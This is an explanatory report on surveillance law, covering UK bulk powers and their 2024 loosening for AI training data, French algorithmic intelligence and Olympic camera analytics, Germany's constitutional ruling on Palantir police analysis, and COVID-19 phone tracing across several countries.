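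Anderson recruited a former technology director of GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency and a barrister experienced in challenging secret evidence. In about two months they studied some 60 cases, questioned around 85 intelligence officials, read internal papers and watched analysts at work. They found that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on bulk interception. Bulk personal datasets had helped MI5 pick one extremist out of a pool of about 27,000 people and MI6 confirm partial identities on 20,000 Islamic State registration forms. Anderson concluded that there was a proven case for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking, which nobody had used. He found that alternatives existed in some cases but were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

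The agencies chose the cases, and the published versions leave out most of the detail. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, argued that targeted methods would have worked in several of them and that others gave too little information to judge. Anderson agreed that some gave too little information, but after seeing the full files he disagreed that targeted methods would have worked.

Anderson found that MI5's bulk phone records had almost certainly helped to save lives, whereas the American oversight board found no case in which the NSA's had been decisive. The two reviews used somewhat different criteria, since Anderson gave weight to speed and convenience as well as to outcomes. The agencies may also have got different value from similar data because their practices differed. Neither possibility establishes whether the British records would have met the American board's test.

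He made one recommendation, a panel of independent technologists to advise the new commissioner, and Parliament accepted it.

### What the European courts required

Three weeks after the Investigatory Powers Act became law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the 2014 emergency Act in *Tele2/Watson*. Labour MP Tom Watson had brought the British half of the case with Conservative MP David Davis, who withdrew when he became a minister. The court held that EU law forbade the "general and indiscriminate" retention of everyone's communications data to fight crime. Governments could require retention for particular groups or places linked to serious crime, but a court or independent body had to approve access to the data in advance.

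The new Act had the same weaknesses on access, and in April 2018 the High Court in London gave the government six months to fix them. Ministers allowed access to the more revealing data only for serious crime and moved the approval of most requests from the police to an independent office. The court let retention continue, reasoning that the system was not indiscriminate because a minister had to justify each order requiring a company to keep data.

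The Court of Justice relaxed its position on general retention in October 2020. In a French case, *La Quadrature du Net*, it allowed such retention for a limited period when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body can review the order. A government may renew the order while the threat persists, so a permanent threat could justify almost permanent retention. On the same day, in a case brought by Privacy International, the court ruled out the British practice of making phone companies hand all their communications data to MI5 and GCHQ. In 2024 it also let governments retain internet addresses to investigate ordinary crime, provided that they keep those addresses apart from other data. By then its rulings no longer bound Britain, which had left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020.

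The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court and still binds Britain, was more permissive about interception from the start. In *Big Brother Watch*, its 2021 judgment on the pre-2016 law, it accepted that a state may choose to intercept communications in bulk. But it faulted the law for lacking independent authorisation, for letting warrant applications omit the categories of search terms, and for allowing the use of terms that identified a particular person without prior approval. The 2016 Act's double lock had already fixed the first fault. None of these rulings permanently took a bulk power away from the British agencies, but they did much to determine who must approve its use.

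### Easier rules for data that trains AI

The 2016 Act applied the double lock to every bulk personal dataset an agency kept, whether it held medical files or newspaper articles. In 2023 the agencies asked to exempt datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, reviewed the request. His likely examples included news articles, academic papers, podcasts, public records and material from video-sharing sites.

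Training AI models was a large part of the case for loosening the 2016 rules. GCHQ's researchers had used bulk datasets to build a model that searches English and foreign-language documents together, and MI5 was training software to spot firearms in images. Such models need large amounts of varied data, which developers swap in and out by trial and error. The 2016 rules made staff check each dataset for sensitive material such as health records before keeping it, which is hardly feasible for text from billions of web pages. Anderson heard that new data scientists were baffled to spend months getting warrants for training data that any company could download.

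Anderson gave four reasons for agreeing. He said that the change was minor, that other countries had no rules as strict, that the delays were harming operations, and that a "slow-motion struggle between states for global supremacy" was replacing terrorism as the agencies' main work. The Home Office had likewise linked the reform to "systemic competition". Security competition was therefore an explicit reason for relaxing a limit. But Anderson treated it as context, and most of the practical complaints, about recruitment, paperwork and commercial partners, would have existed without Russia or China. By the time the amending Act became law in April 2024, the Home Office was stressing the need to stay "ahead of our adversaries", as Police Professional's *'Urgent changes' to Investigatory Powers Act receive Royal Assent* reported.

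The agencies had first proposed to approve these datasets themselves. The Act requires a judge's approval, as Anderson insisted, but gives the minister's role to the head of the agency. Once a judge has approved a category of data, the agency can add new datasets to it without returning to the judge each time. The Act also tightened one rule by requiring a warrant when agencies examine bulk datasets held by others.

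Privacy International (2023) objected that Parliament had foreseen every development since 2016, because Anderson's earlier report had discussed big data and machine learning at length. Anderson conceded that most of the trends had been predicted, but answered that they had continued and that AI in particular had improved faster than before. His reply is fair on the need for data, but it doesn't answer the other half of the objection, that more powerful analysis calls for stronger safeguards.

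The test has a gap because it considers how public the data already is but not how the agencies will use it. Anderson thought that the intended use might matter too, but the agencies did not develop the point and he did not pursue it. A podcast archive is harmless to listen to, but much less so as material for a system that recognises voices. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify for the lighter rules, and GCHQ about 8%. Those shares describe what the agencies held under the old rules, and easier approval gives them a reason to collect more such data.

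The 2024 Act also loosened the rules on internet connection records. Under one of the 2016 conditions, investigators could ask who had used a service only if they already knew the service and the time of use. Now they can look for unknown suspects by pattern, for example by searching for devices that connect to banking apps and to a fraudster's server at the same moment. Graham Smith, a lawyer who responded to Anderson's consultation, had warned against loosening the conditions because the power was useful, since Parliament presumably expected it to be useful when granting it. Anderson recommended the change but suggested confining it to the intelligence agencies at first. Parliament also extended it to the National Crime Agency.

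## Automated analysis by French intelligence and German police

Britain's Act deals mostly with who may approve the collection and storage of data. France and Germany have also had to decide how far software may search data about people who aren't suspected of anything. The French parliament allowed such searches as temporary experiments. Germany's constitutional court made their legality depend on the danger the police are trying to prevent.

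### An alert first, a name second

The intelligence law of July 2015 let the French services run software on phone and internet traffic to detect connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. Parliament passed it six months after the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, although the government had begun work on it earlier. The software, which officials call "the algorithm", searches connection data (the French term for metadata) for behaviour that the services associate with terrorists. The patterns it looks for are secret, but an invented example would be a phone that contacts a known propaganda channel, goes silent for a week and returns with a new SIM card.

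To run an algorithm, a service applies to the prime minister and specifies what the software will look for. The CNCTR, an independent commission that the same law created, gives its opinion before the prime minister decides. The initial authorisation lasts two months, and a request to renew it must state how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant they were. The software may not reveal who anyone is. After an alert, the service needs another CNCTR opinion and a second authorisation from the prime minister to identify the person and collect the related data. The service has 60 days to use that data and must then delete it unless it confirms the threat.

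Under the American phone records programme, an NSA analyst needed a suspicious number before searching, whereas the French software scans the traffic of people under no suspicion to find suspects. The second authorisation is therefore important, because it is the first time anyone outside the service considers a particular person. Even then, the commission has only an alert to go on, and the alert's quality depends on a pattern that the commission approved weeks earlier.

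### From experiment to permanent law

The experiment was due to end on 31 December 2018. The services started their first algorithm only in October 2017, and in the same month Parliament extended the deadline to the end of 2020. The pandemic then disrupted the parliamentary timetable, so Parliament added another year. In July 2021 it made the power permanent for counterterrorism and also let the algorithms process full web addresses. A web address can show which article somebody read or what they searched for, so it reveals much more than most metadata.

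The EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled on the algorithms in its 2020 judgment *La Quadrature du Net*, which also relaxed its position on data retention. It accepted automated analysis of everyone's traffic only while a state faces a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or independent body can make a binding decision on its use. The 2021 law therefore strengthened the commission's role. If the prime minister overrides its objection, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must decide before the algorithm can run.

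Three algorithms were running by the end of 2018 and six by June 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026). That is slow growth for a power that critics expected to become a general dragnet, but the count doesn't show how much traffic each algorithm scans or how many alerts proved useful. The government sent the assessment behind the 2026 figure to the chairs of the law and defence committees in both chambers, so few other members of parliament can judge whether the algorithms work.

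In July 2024, a French law against foreign interference allowed intelligence services to use algorithms to look for the activity of foreign powers and threats to national defence, on trial until mid-2028. This is the only step in France's adoption of algorithmic surveillance that rivalry between states directly explains, but it extended a system already permanently authorised for detecting terrorism.

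In 2025 Parliament tried to extend algorithmic surveillance to organised crime through a law against drug trafficking. On 12 June the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down an article that would have permitted mass algorithmic processing of web addresses. In *Loi Narcotrafic*, two Green members of parliament welcomed the decision because they regarded the measure as a serious attack on privacy (Amirshahi and Regol, 2025). The Council let other contested parts of the law stand, including the remote activation of electronic devices.

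A year later the same kind of analysis spread to cars. The RIPOST law, which Parliament adopted on 21 July 2026, extends the storage of number-plate records to a year and lets the intelligence services run algorithms on vehicle movements, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The campaign group, which brought the 2020 case, opposes the law. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes the access to number-plate data as effectively a new intelligence technique. The Constitutional Council approved nearly the whole law.

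### Cameras for the Olympic Games

France's second experiment involved video surveillance. Cities such as Nice and Marseille had bought software that analyses live camera footage before any law clearly allowed it. A law of 19 May 2023 authorised the technology until 31 March 2025 to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, but excluded facial recognition. The Constitutional Council upheld the law, subject to several binding interpretations, in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023).

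The software could look only for a fixed set of events. *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists eight, including abandoned objects, weapons, people in prohibited areas, crowd movements and fires. When the software detected one, it alerted an operator to the relevant camera, and the operator decided what to do. The potential appeal is clear at the national railway, the SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

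The law also required an evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the police and transport companies. Its members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games. The figures below cover the Paris metro operator RATP during the Olympics.

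| What the software looked for | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in prohibited areas | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Crowds that were too dense | 305 | 41 | 1 |

The operators received 2,085 alerts, of which 14, or about one in 150, deserved attention. Most of the others were technically correct. For example, the software detected people entering restricted zones, but they were often maintenance workers.

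Detection of abandoned luggage, for which the transport companies had the highest hopes, produced the most mistakes. The SNCF's system confused luggage with benches, bins, puddles and reflections, and sometimes mistook people sitting still, notably homeless people, for objects. During the Olympics, its operators judged 21 of its 270 luggage alerts relevant. Fire detection reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs. In Cannes, the only town to take part, the software once mistook the pavement for a fallen person.

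During the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required an officer on the spot. Later tests in the town went better because staff had chosen the cameras more carefully and raised the alert threshold. Those tests led officers to make one check, which involved a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

The committee found that very few interventions depended on the software. It counted one for the Paris police and seven for the SNCF, three of them before the Games. This is partly because the Olympics were a poor test. Thousands of police, soldiers and volunteers were already watching the venues, so the software was least useful at the event that had justified it. It worked best on a large uninhabited island beside the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols could not cover all the ground but could arrive quickly.

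The software's false alarms are well documented, but nobody knows how often it made the more dangerous error of missing an incident. Measuring this requires people to watch the same footage and note what the software failed to report, or to stage incidents in front of the cameras. The committee asked for such tests, but only some operators carried them out, and only occasionally. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool.

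The Comité d'évaluation found no breach of the law and no discriminatory use, but warned that people could get used to the technology. It declined to say whether the experiment should continue, which it considered a political choice.

### An experiment that outlived its event

The Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez, told members of parliament in September 2024, four months before the committee reported, that he favoured renewal. The users wanted more than renewal. RATP staff suggested detecting fights and following individuals without biometric analysis, and asked for permanent authorisations at some sites. Some SNCF operators wanted to search for particular people in real time.

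A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, thought the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. It counted the users' enthusiasm and the favourable finding on liberties as reasons for continuing the trial. A longer trial is defensible for a new technology tested in bad conditions, but it also means that an experiment can be extended because it produced too little evidence.

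Parliament first tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council removed the extension because it had nothing to do with the rest of the bill. *Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (Levain, 2025), La Quadrature du Net's submission on the drugs law, cites this ruling. The Council did not object to the cameras themselves, so the government put the extension in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which set a new end date of 31 December 2027.

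That date falls more than two years before the Games that were supposed to justify the extension. In a committee debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a speaker pointed out the gap but still supported the extension, adding that an experiment should not go on for ever. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by members of the far-right National Rally to end the experiment a year earlier, failed in committee in December 2025, more than eight months after the old authority had expired.

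In July 2026, less than halfway through the new period, the RIPOST law moved the end date to 2030. RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026) describes the bill, a public order measure that dealt with street racing, nitrous oxide and fines for drug use. Nuñez, who had earlier headed one of the system's main users, sponsored the bill as interior minister, asking Parliament to prolong the system.

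The law also extended the cameras' use beyond particular events to buildings and public places permanently exposed to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net expects near-permanent use and notes that the ministry had not yet published the list of buildings. The Senate's wording, which an amendment in the Assemblée nationale brought back into the debate, does require the authorities to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer apply. It also moved the date in the paragraph on evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

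### The German court's test

The German dispute concerned software that searches records the police already hold. The American company Palantir supplied Hesse's system, hessenDATA, which connects databases that used to be separate. Officers used it thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a law almost identical to Hesse's but never applied it. A group of civil rights organisations led by GFF, which brings test cases on fundamental rights, challenged both laws. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found them unconstitutional.

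The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that Germans have a constitutional right to decide what happens to information about them. Automated analysis interferes with that right for everyone whose data it uses, including someone who once reported a stolen bicycle. The interference can be justified, but more severe interference needs a stronger justification. The court assesses severity in two stages.

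The court first considers how the police obtained the data. The authority that collected the data may usually treat them as leads if it uses them for the same task and to protect the same interests. The court treats use for a new purpose as if the police were collecting the data afresh. They may use the data only if there is a specific lead and the new purpose is comparable in weight to the one that justified the original collection. Using records from bugged homes or hacked computers requires still stronger reasons. Hesse and Hamburg mixed data from many sources with almost no rules to preserve these distinctions.

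Purpose limits are not enough, however, because software can produce knowledge that none of the databases contained. Linking a car, an address and a witness statement may yield a nearly full profile of a person. The court therefore then considers how much data the analysis uses, what kind of data it is, and what the software may do with it. It treats open-ended searches for statistical anomalies as a more serious intrusion than matching a name an officer has typed in. It treats predictions of how dangerous a person is as more serious still, along with methods that make more errors, are more prone to discrimination or are hard to retrace.

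The result determines how serious and how definite the danger must be:

| Severity of the analysis | What the police must be protecting | How definite the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | Identifiable |
| Less serious | Interests of at least considerable weight | Identifiable |
| Less serious | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than identifiable |
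| No deeper than slow manual work would allow, or aimed only at finding dangerous places | Interests that fit the purpose limits | No separate threshold |

Laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to use automated analysis to prevent any crime on a long list that included merely preparatory acts, and to prepare for prosecuting future crimes. These powers were serious because they would have let officers profile people and their circles "with just one click", but the laws did not require an identifiable danger. A danger is identifiable when facts point to a particular kind of event and to particular people, even if the police cannot yet say when the event will happen.

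Self-learning systems count as especially intrusive because they can develop patterns that no officer chose. The judges worried that such software could drift from its original programming until nobody could explain a result, and that the state could then lose control of it. They added that software from private companies or other countries carries a risk of hidden manipulation or access to the data. They did not forbid AI, but a legislature that wants the lighter thresholds must restrict the methods in law, and one that allows self-learning systems must add further safeguards.

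Both governments could point out that their software did less than the law allowed. Hesse's police said they always started from an actual or suspected crime. The court answered that it had to judge what the law permits, including uses that become possible only with future technology. In France, by contrast, the committee said the video experiment had included too few products to show whether AI suits video surveillance in general.

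Hamburg's provision was void immediately, but Hesse could keep using its system until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. Officers needed concrete facts suggesting a particularly serious crime, and reason to expect similar ones that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from intercepted calls, informants and other intrusive methods.

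### New laws and more purchases

The judgment did not slow the spread of the software for long. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for VeRA, the Palantir system his state had ordered. Bavaria passed the law in 2024 and put VeRA into service. Hesse rewrote its law in the summer of 2023. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in spring 2025, before its police could lawfully use the system, and changed its police law that November.

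In 2023 the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser, declined to adopt VeRA for the federal police forces, though Bavaria's contract allowed them to use it. Her government changed its position on automated analysis in general after a knife attack in Solingen killed three people in August 2024. It proposed allowing federal police to analyse their data automatically, but the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, blocked the bill that October, partly because conservative-led states wanted it to go further. After the change of government in 2025, Alexander Dobrindt reopened the question of whether to use Palantir. The intelligence law of November 2026 then gave the foreign and domestic intelligence services their own legal basis for automated analysis.

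An attack and a change of minister both came between Faeser's refusal and Dobrindt's review, so neither fully explains the change. The states bought the system more because a finished product was available. Bavaria's contract allowed other states to buy it without a new tender, and police forces had wanted to connect their databases for years.

### An end date or a threshold

The German test would probably distinguish between the two French systems. The Olympic cameras detected events and identified nobody, which puts them near the bottom of the court's scale of intrusion. The intelligence algorithms scan the connections of people under no suspicion for secret patterns, which puts them near the top. France gave both a trial period and renewed both. An end date doesn't account for how severe the intrusion is, and it works only if a later parliament lets the program end.

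Parliament had little reason to end the camera trial. The 2023 law specified what the committee should evaluate but not what result would count as failure, and the people with the most experience of the cameras wanted to keep them. The expiry dates in Section 702 in the United States had at least led to close votes on what the FBI could do. In France, the clearest refusals came from the Constitutional Council, which was enforcing permanent rules, and one of them, on the transport law, was purely procedural.

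The French experiment produced public evidence of how often metro alerts mattered, and the German case has no comparable evidence. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the state governments' claims that automated analysis was effective and that less intrusive methods would not work as well. It did not ask how many of Hesse's thousands of searches had prevented a crime. Its test could therefore allow useless software as long as its use is narrow.

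The threshold, by contrast, does not expire, and a government cannot avoid it by upgrading the software. Its weakness is slow enforcement. The complaint against Hesse, filed in 2019, took four years to succeed, and the police kept using the system in the meantime. GFF has since challenged Bavaria's law too, but the police there still use VeRA.

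## Phone tracking during the COVID-19 pandemic

French and German courts and legislators argued over how far software may search data that the state already holds. In 2020 governments had to decide whether to build a central record of people's contacts at all. The record was for contact tracing, which means finding the people an infected person may have infected and asking them to stay at home. Interviewers can do this by telephone, but patients forget meetings and cannot name strangers they sat near on a bus. A phone's location or Bluetooth signal can fill those gaps. Nearly every country faced the same threat within weeks, so the threat cannot explain why Israel used its security service while Germany settled on a system that kept the state from learning who had met whom.

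### Israel turns to its security service

Before the pandemic, phone companies had already been sending the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, metadata on all Israeli communications, including phone locations, for nearly two decades (Cahane, 2021, *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*). The law behind this database was public, but Israelis learned that the database, known as the Tool, existed only when a newspaper exposed it in 2020.

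Israeli legislators had once tried to keep the service out of civilian matters. A 1998 bill would have let the government give it new tasks to protect "essential interests of the state". Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, objected that this could cover economic or social policy, and the final law of 2002 speaks of "essential national security interests" instead. The Knesset narrowed the clause but did not remove it, and in 2020 the government relied on it to track COVID-19.

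Israel's state comptroller later found that the Shin Bet had started tracing around 8 March 2020 without any legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations about a week later, when the newly elected Knesset had no committees to supervise them. On 19 March the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, ordered the tracing to stop within five days unless the Knesset set up those committees. The Knesset did so, and on 31 March one of the committees approved a government decision based on the 2002 law.

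The health ministry sent the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The service worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to isolate.

The Supreme Court of Israel accepted in *HCJ 2109/20*, a ruling of 26 April 2020, that an epidemic could threaten national security, but only if the danger was severe and imminent. The judges reasoned that urgency allows a government to act without parliament's approval for only a few weeks. For the phone tracking to continue, the Knesset had to pass a temporary law.

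As an example, they cited other emergency regulations that had let the police use phone locations to check whether people were obeying quarantine orders. When the government put that power into a bill, a Knesset committee examined it in four meetings with privacy and health experts. Members expressed reservations, and the government let the power lapse, although the threat had not changed in those weeks.

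The Shin Bet's tracing also stopped in June, when infections were low. Infections rose again, and on 20 July the Knesset voted 48 to 23 for a law allowing the tracing to resume. The law would expire after six months, each authorisation could last at most 21 days, and the ministry could ask for help only if there had been more than 200 new cases that day or the day before. Despite these limits, the government issued 12 authorisations in a row, so the tracing never paused. In December the Knesset dissolved because it had not passed a budget. Although legislators had deliberately left an extension clause out of the law, a constitutional rule that keeps expiring laws in force during elections extended it to July 2021.

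### A wrong answer for two in five

The Supreme Court of Israel intervened again on 1 March 2021. Its ruling in *HCJ 6732/20* (2021) left the law in place but found that the government had kept using the Tool on everyone although circumstances had changed. The country had tripled its human contact tracers to about 3,000 and vaccinated millions of people, and the Shin Bet itself wanted a smaller role. From 14 March, the government could use the Tool only for patients who refused to cooperate with tracers or reported no contacts.

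Justice Isaac Amit cited official figures showing that the ministry told 878,048 people to isolate between July and early December 2020. Of these, 580,083 appealed and 346,831 won, or 39.5% of everyone told to isolate. Location data can show that two people were at the same address but not whether a wall or floor separated them. Amit estimated that mistaken orders had caused between 1.2 and 1.6 million days of isolation.

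The tracking also found a smaller share of patients than officials had said. In October the health ministry told the Knesset that only the Shin Bet had found about 25% of confirmed patients. After the ministry corrected its method, the share was 10.57% at the start of a two-month period that autumn and 6.17% at the end.

The ministry nevertheless calculated that the Tool had prevented 43,529 infections and 366 deaths by December. It started from the 43,572 patients whom only the Shin Bet had found, and assumed that each would have infected half a person on average, who would have infected half a person in turn, and so on for ten rounds:

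0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.999

The model therefore counts one prevented infection for almost every patient the Tool found. This is accurate only if isolation stopped all further spread and nobody else would have warned these people. The total also included the early months, when there were few human tracers. Amit suspected there were so few because the government was relying on the Shin Bet. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez made a similar point about the ministry's voluntary app, which about a million people had installed. She thought few people would bother with it if a more powerful system tracked them anyway.

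Justice Noam Sohlberg would have rejected the petition. He argued that thousands of tracers were more likely to leak secrets than the handful of professionals running a machine, and that using the Tool only on uncooperative patients would make it look like a punishment. The first argument has some force because interviewers learn intimate details, but a patient knows what an interviewer asks, and the interviewer does not work for a counter-terrorism agency. Amit wrote that no other Western democracy had enlisted "its clandestine spy agency" against the pandemic, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

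The law expired in July 2021. The Omicron variant appeared that November, and within days the government revived the tracing under emergency regulations lasting five days. The court upheld them because they were brief and covered only suspected Omicron cases. The government then let them lapse. *Israel halts controversial tech to track omicron variant* (Ben Zion, 2021) mentions an ombudsman's objection that the method did not work. Cahane thinks that opposition from several parties in the Knesset deterred the government from proposing a new law. The Tool had by then become part of officials' ordinary planning, and Cahane notes that they had used it in a pandemic exercise weeks before the revival.

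### South Korea's standing power

When the pandemic began, South Korea already had a law that let health agencies trace patients' movements. Parliament passed it after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) spread through the country's hospitals in 2015. *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea* reports that investigators in that outbreak checked patients' statements against security cameras, phone records and card payments, although no rule clearly reconciled this with the data protection law. As in Israel, officials used the method before the law clearly allowed it, but South Korea's parliament acted between emergencies and made the power permanent.

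In 2020 the South Korean government took about a month to turn a platform built for "smart cities" into a tracing system. *National Disaster Management System* reports that the system combined phone locations with card payments to reconstruct a person's movements within ten minutes. Authorities also published patients' routes, so neighbours and employers could sometimes recognise them. After an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul, in May 2020, officials obtained the details of people who had spent more than 30 minutes in the area, whether or not they had entered a club. Some of the clubs served gay customers, and many visitors feared being outed. In April 2024 the Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about this data collection, according to COVID and Constitutionalism's *South Korea*.

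During the pandemic, South Korea's parliament allowed local governments to request location data themselves, but required authorities to publish only necessary details, delete information once it had served its purpose and report every year on how they handled personal data (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*). Shin and Ki conclude that the law effectively balances health and privacy. However, the three experts who classified the legislation for the study had helped to make it, so this conclusion is partly a judgement on their own work.

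### Matching on the phone

Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a different approach in April 2020. They called it exposure notification, and it resembled a design called DP-3T by a group of mostly European academics. The phones, not the state, recorded who had been near whom:

1. Each day the phone generates a random key and derives from it a series of codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth. The code changes every 10 to 20 minutes, so a bystander cannot follow one phone through the day.
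2. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for 14 days, with the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the daily keys from the infectious period to a server. The server receives no names, places or contacts.
4. Every phone regularly downloads the new keys, recalculates the codes that belong to them and compares these with its own list.
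5. If the matches are close enough and last long enough, the phone warns its owner, and nobody else learns of it.

A police officer with full access to the server would find only a list of random numbers. But the system wasn't perfectly private. Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could use the published keys to link one infected person's broadcasts over a day. In 2021 researchers also found that Android phones wrote the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to change its software.

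Britain and Germany first wanted central designs, in which phones would upload the list of codes they had received and a government server would work out whom to warn. Health officials had good reasons to want this, because a central server could help them see where infections were happening, spot malicious reports and adjust the criteria for a warning as scientists learned more. But iPhones restricted apps' use of Bluetooth when they were not open on the screen, and Apple would lift the restriction only for apps that used its own system.

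Germany dropped its plan for a central contact-tracing system on 26 April 2020, after some 300 scientists signed a letter warning that such systems could become tools of mass surveillance. Britain tested its own app on the Isle of Wight until June and found that it detected only 4% of iPhones. France kept a central design. In the first three weeks, 1.9 million people downloaded its app, which warned 14 of them of possible exposure to the virus.

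The scientists' arguments mattered in Germany, but in Britain the decisive factor was Apple and Google's refusal to supply what the government wanted. The companies enforced their terms again in April 2021, when they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited. The limit was effective, but voters had not chosen it, and the companies could have withdrawn it as easily as they imposed it.

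### The English and Welsh app

The app that replaced the Isle of Wight version gives the best evidence that a decentralised system can work. Wymant and colleagues (2021, *Nature*) studied its use from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people warned later had symptoms and tested positive, a share similar to that among contacts found by human tracers.

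They estimated the number of infections averted in two ways. One was a model that took 6% of the 1.7 million warnings, or about 102,000 infected people, then adjusted for how much transmission a warning could still prevent, how well people stayed at home and how many further infections each case would have caused. The result was 284,000 averted cases, with a plausible range from 108,000 to 450,000. That is nearly three averted cases for each infected person warned, so much of the total depends on assumptions about how long the chains of infection would have been.

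The other method did not need those assumptions. Wymant and colleagues compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar earlier case numbers but different levels of app use, and adjusted for differences such as poverty. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000. People may be more careful in areas where many install a health app, which would make the app look more effective than it was. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it's reassuring that both found a substantial effect, even though the higher estimate is twice the lower one.

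*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same research group, estimated that the app averted about one million cases in its first year. Its contributors included staff of the company that built the app and the agency that ran it. Few others could have done the work, because the app's privacy design left only anonymous totals to analyse. The estimated effect was smaller in Canada, where far fewer people used the country's app. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used a similar model and estimated that the app averted roughly 6,000 to 11,000 infections from March to July 2021.

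### When the police asked for the data

Singapore's TraceTogether stored encounters on the phone in encrypted form, but the health ministry held the key and each user's phone number, and infected users had to upload their records. A minister promised in June 2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. By then nearly four in five residents were using the system. In February parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law narrowed police access but still fell short of the original promise. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the episode is weaker evidence of what voters in a competitive democracy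 would accept.

In Germany, the private app Luca recorded visits to restaurants and bars for contact tracing, and the infection protection law barred any other use of the data. Luca encrypted the data so that a venue and a health office had to act together to read it. After a man died in a fall outside a pub in Mainz in November 2021, the police asked the local health office for the guest list. According to the app's operator, the office obtained it by simulating an infection. Police contacted 21 people as possible witnesses. The prosecutors apologised, and several states dropped the app.

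In May 2020 Australia's parliament made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use data from the national COVIDSafe app for anything but contact tracing. There is no known case of police using that data. Western Australia had no such law for its separate venue check-in app, and state police used the app's records in a murder investigation. The state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. The police culture and the emergency were the same in both cases, and the results differed where the legal protection did, although COVIDSafe data was also much less useful to detectives. COVIDSafe cost more than A$21 million and found only two infected people whom human tracers had missed.

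Norway's first app collected GPS locations as well as Bluetooth contacts and stored them centrally. In June 2020, two months after its launch, the data protection authority warned that it would ban the app's data processing because, with few infections in the country, the benefit no longer justified the intrusion. The warning led the public health institute to stop the app and delete the data before any expiry date or lawsuit. Its replacement that December used the Apple and Google system.

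### What was left

| System | Who could identify a user's contacts | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, Shin Bet tracing | Security service and health ministry | Law expired in July 2021, brief revival that November; the Tool remains |
| South Korea, location and card data | Health authorities | Legal power remains |
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Health ministry, after an upload | Closed in February 2023; ministry deleted the data except records from one murder case |
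| Australia, COVIDSafe | State health officials, after an upload | Closed in August 2022 |
| Germany, Luca | Health office and venue together | Operator ended contact tracing and deleted the data in 2022 |
| Norway, first app | Public health institute | Stopped in June 2020, data deleted |
| England and Wales, NHS COVID-19 | Nobody | Closed in April 2023 |

Most of the systems built for the pandemic are gone. The two that left a lasting capability, in Israel and South Korea, relied on data that phone companies generate anyway. Israel had the database before 2020 and needed only permission to use it for contact tracing, so the government could restart the tracing within days of Omicron's arrival. In South Korea, a permanent statute authorizes the tracing. The makers of tracing apps had to persuade millions of people to install them, and users could remove them at any time.

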